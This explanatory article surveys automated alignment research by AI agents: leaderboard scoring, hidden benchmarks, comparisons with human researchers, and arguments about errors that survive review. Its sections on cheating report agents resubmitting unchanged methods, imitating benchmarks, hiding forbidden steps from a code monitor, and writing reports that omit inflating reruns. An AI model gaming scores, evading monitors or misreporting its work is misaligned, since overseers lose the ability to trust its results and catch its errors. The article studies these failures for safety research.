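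Experiments of this kind are too expensive to use as a training reward. At the study's rates of pay, labour and reviews cost about $2,900 per idea. Scoring 64 outputs for a single prompt, the number *DeepSeekMath* uses, would cost more than $180,000, excluding computing. Si and colleagues suggest training a reward model on the results of past experiments instead. Its labels would be outcomes instead of opinions, but a policy could still learn to write ideas whose success the reward model overpredicts.

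### Agents that optimise a measured result

Where experiments are cheap, an agent can run hundreds of them and use the results directly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a test from April in which agents looked for better ways for a weak model to teach a stronger one. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The agents tried to raise the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

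$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student's score} - \text{teacher's score}}{\text{student's best possible score} - \text{teacher's score}}$$

If the teacher scores 60% and the student could reach 80% with perfect training, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings and receiving a score for each attempt. They reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

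That result came from chat tasks and carried over only partly to other tasks. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but made coding worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. This was an early trial of a single method, but it is consistent with the agents' tendency to exploit quirks of the particular models and data they work with. Some agents also found ways to get correct answers without using the weak teacher, which defeated the purpose of the experiment. Anthropic detected and disqualified those entries.

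In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, extended this approach to ten unwanted behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour in parallel:

1. An agent reads a survey of earlier research and the results so far, then proposes a training method.
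2. It describes the method in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, checks that the code matches the paper and obeys the rules. The method must not use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains a small open model for about 30 minutes.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and adds the result to a shared leaderboard. The cycle repeats for up to 48 hours.

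Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, the program computed what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method closed. The final score was the geometric mean of these fractions. Fractions of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.43, although their ordinary average is 0.63, and a single zero would make the whole score zero. An agent therefore can't score well by exploiting one benchmark and neglecting the others.

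The best methods closed between 26% of the gap, for sycophancy, and 96%, for reward hacking. The figure for deception was 82%.

### Were the gains real?

For each behaviour, Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark hidden from the agents. The method at the top of the leaderboard beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. They then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so they needed a new test for the winner, as with any reused holdout set.

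That test was Petri, a tool that puts a model through simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than no training for almost every behaviour and conversation length. The gains also held when Chen and colleagues applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. But when the agents optimised a single benchmark, the gains did not generalise.

A model that refuses every request will never comply with a harmful one, but it is useless. Chen and colleagues therefore rejected any method that significantly lowered performance on tests of general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. These tests can miss small losses. With 200 questions and 60% accuracy, for example, the 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points in each direction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the tests also can't detect damage to other abilities.

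These measurements still depend partly on opinion. Simple rules score some of the benchmarks, but language models grade others, and Petri also relies on a model's judgement. A method could raise its scores somewhat by exploiting those judges' errors, although it would have to fool several scorers at once.

Another experiment lacked the separate final test. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. Petri provided both the score the agent was raising and the final comparison, so the result is good evidence that an agent can raise Petri's score quickly, but weaker evidence that the two models are almost equally safe.

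### How fair was the comparison with people?

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety. The researchers had up to eight hours each, and their ideas covered seven of the ten behaviours. Chen and colleagues implemented the ideas and scored them on the same benchmarks. The agents' best method won on all seven behaviours, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea.

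The agents had large advantages. They could see their scores and try again, while the researchers submitted an idea without testing it. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it. On three of the seven behaviours, the human baseline was weak because no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check.

The comparison between agents and humans also depends on what is averaged. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap over several runs, while six researchers' ideas closed an average of 20%. But the agents' average uses the best method from each whole search, while the researchers' average uses single attempts. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

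Chen and colleagues see this as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose the benchmarks, agents would search for promising methods, and people would refine what the agents find. An agent costs about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for one of the researchers, so even a wasteful search can be worth running. Starting from a human idea didn't help the agents, however. Thirty runs that began with one did about as well as 30 that began without one.

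### What the final score leaves out

After the runs, Chen and colleagues used an automated monitor to search 1,601 trajectories (records of an agent's actions and reasoning). They found cheating in 39 (2.4%) and excluded those results. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it built training data to imitate a benchmark, and in eight it tried to hide a forbidden step from the monitor that approved the code. Some cases involved more than one of these. None of the 39 produced a reported method, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard, through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

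The 2.4% includes only detected cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cases, so it may have missed the same things in each role. It still tends to reveal an intention to cheat in its written reasoning, but later models may not. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that automated monitors miss many of the hacks in long records of agents' work.

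A whole run is also hard to judge from its scores, because lucky resubmissions can look like progress. Someone has to read the work to tell the difference, but the agents produce far more methods than people could check by rerunning them. The short papers help because an agent has to finish its paper before seeing the result, so it can't make up a rationale afterwards.

Write-ups without such a safeguard can mislead readers even when the measurement is sound. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but this fell to 15% once Epoch AI left out gains from reruns and allowed for the slower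 training of Sol's method. Fable 5 made no real improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to score well. Their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measures, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both also said little about the existing work their methods were based on. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reviewer who checked each sentence could have missed the problem. This was a single task, so it can't show how common such write-ups are.

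Agents could succeed in Chen and colleagues' experiments by adapting published techniques, and 98% of the proposed methods for sycophancy used the same one. Epoch AI asked for an invention, which may explain why agents did so much worse in its study. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* similarly distinguishes tasks with verifiable results from open-ended research, for which it argues current agents don't yet have enough creativity and judgement.

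### Errors that survive review

A developer needs more than benchmark scores to know whether a new AI system is safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that research by AI agents could lead to a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment, even if no agent is trying to sabotage it.

Bowkis and colleagues begin by distinguishing crisp tasks, where people can verify success, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those that people systematically misjudge. Bowkis and colleagues expect many of these in safety research, such as deciding what a laboratory test of honesty implies about a system's behaviour after release.

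Training agents on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the others. Suppose an agent's papers contain 100 errors, of which reviewers would find 90. Training removes 80 of those 90 and none of the 10 hidden ones. The number of errors reviewers find falls ninefold, from 90 to 10, but the true number falls only fivefold, from 100 to 20. Reviewers now miss half of the remaining errors, compared with a tenth before training. If some hidden errors make a paper more persuasive, training could add to them, and reviewers would still see an improvement.

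Errors can also enter when someone combines sound papers into an overall assessment. Suppose each of ten studies has a 30% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, all ten will clear it about six times in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and would clear any system, the chance that they all clear the dangerous one rises to about 5%. As with panels of judges, adding more studies that share the assumption doesn't help. Bowkis and colleagues expect this problem to be worse with AI researchers, because copies of one model share their training, and they can produce too many papers for anyone to trace the assumptions behind each one.

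In most fields, later experiments expose such mistakes, but a developer who trusts a false safety assessment may release a dangerous system before that happens.

This is an argument about future systems, and Bowkis and colleagues don't measure how much harder AI errors are to find than human ones. They accept that human research also contains hidden errors, and that many of the errors AI agents make today are fairly easy to catch. They suggest testing the idea by having non-experts review work that specialists can check, and by giving agents research problems that people solved after the agents' training data ended, so that the answers are known.

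### The case for measurable tasks

Chen and colleagues cite this argument as a reason to begin with failures that have benchmarks. In their experiments, a method gains nothing by persuading a human reader, so the search doesn't favour errors that human readers miss. Errors can still build up in areas the benchmarks don't test. But a developer who finds such a gap can add a benchmark and run every earlier method against it, which is much easier than asking a panel of experts to judge everything again.

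When results are easy to measure, agents may also need less judgement about which ideas to pursue. Anthropic suggests that they could instead try a great many ideas and keep those that work. Research would then depend less on having ideas and more on making sure the experiments measure the right thing.

So far, agents need human help to build useful benchmarks. Li and colleagues had an agent build benchmarks for testing other research agents. When the agent chose the subject itself, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on the resulting benchmark, which was therefore too easy to be useful. On two other benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 scored 83 and 91 when a person had given the agent one sentence of direction, and 66 and 84 when the agent had detailed instructions and selected source material. The size of the benefit from human direction is uncertain because only one run went without it, and that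 run covered a different subject.

Difficulty alone doesn't make a benchmark good, either. AI judges in the same project rejected some draft benchmarks for faults that the scores couldn't reveal, including one that had leaked its own answers.

Some failures can't be benchmarked yet. They may be too new or too rare, or may appear only after an agent has worked for days. An agent that relies on benchmarks has nothing to optimise in these cases, and a good average score across known failures is weak evidence about the rest.

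### Which research questions have a usable measure?

A measure is usable for training if results arrive quickly and cheaply, and if a developer can check them on tests that the agent hasn't seen. Few research questions meet these conditions completely:

| Question | Available measure | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does a training method reduce a known failure? | Several benchmarks, with others hidden from the agent | Whether the benchmarks represent the failure |
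| Does a new method beat an existing one on a set task? | Scores from fresh runs with equal computing time | Whether the method is new and the task matters |
| Does a result hold for larger models? | The same experiment on a larger model | Which models and settings to try |
| Is an idea worth pursuing? | Experimental results, often after weeks of work | Which ideas to try first |
| Is a finding important? | Later use and citations, often years afterwards | Its value before then, and whether citations reflect it |
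| Is a new system safe to release? | Tests of particular behaviours | What the tests imply together about behaviour after release |

The first two questions suit automated research best, as does the third if the developer can afford the larger experiment. For the other three, a developer usually has to decide before the decisive evidence exists, so it relies on someone's preference or on a model that predicts that preference.

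Many projects contain both kinds of question. Chen and colleagues' agents could find out which method scored best without asking anyone's opinion, but only after people had chosen the ten failures and the benchmarks to represent them.
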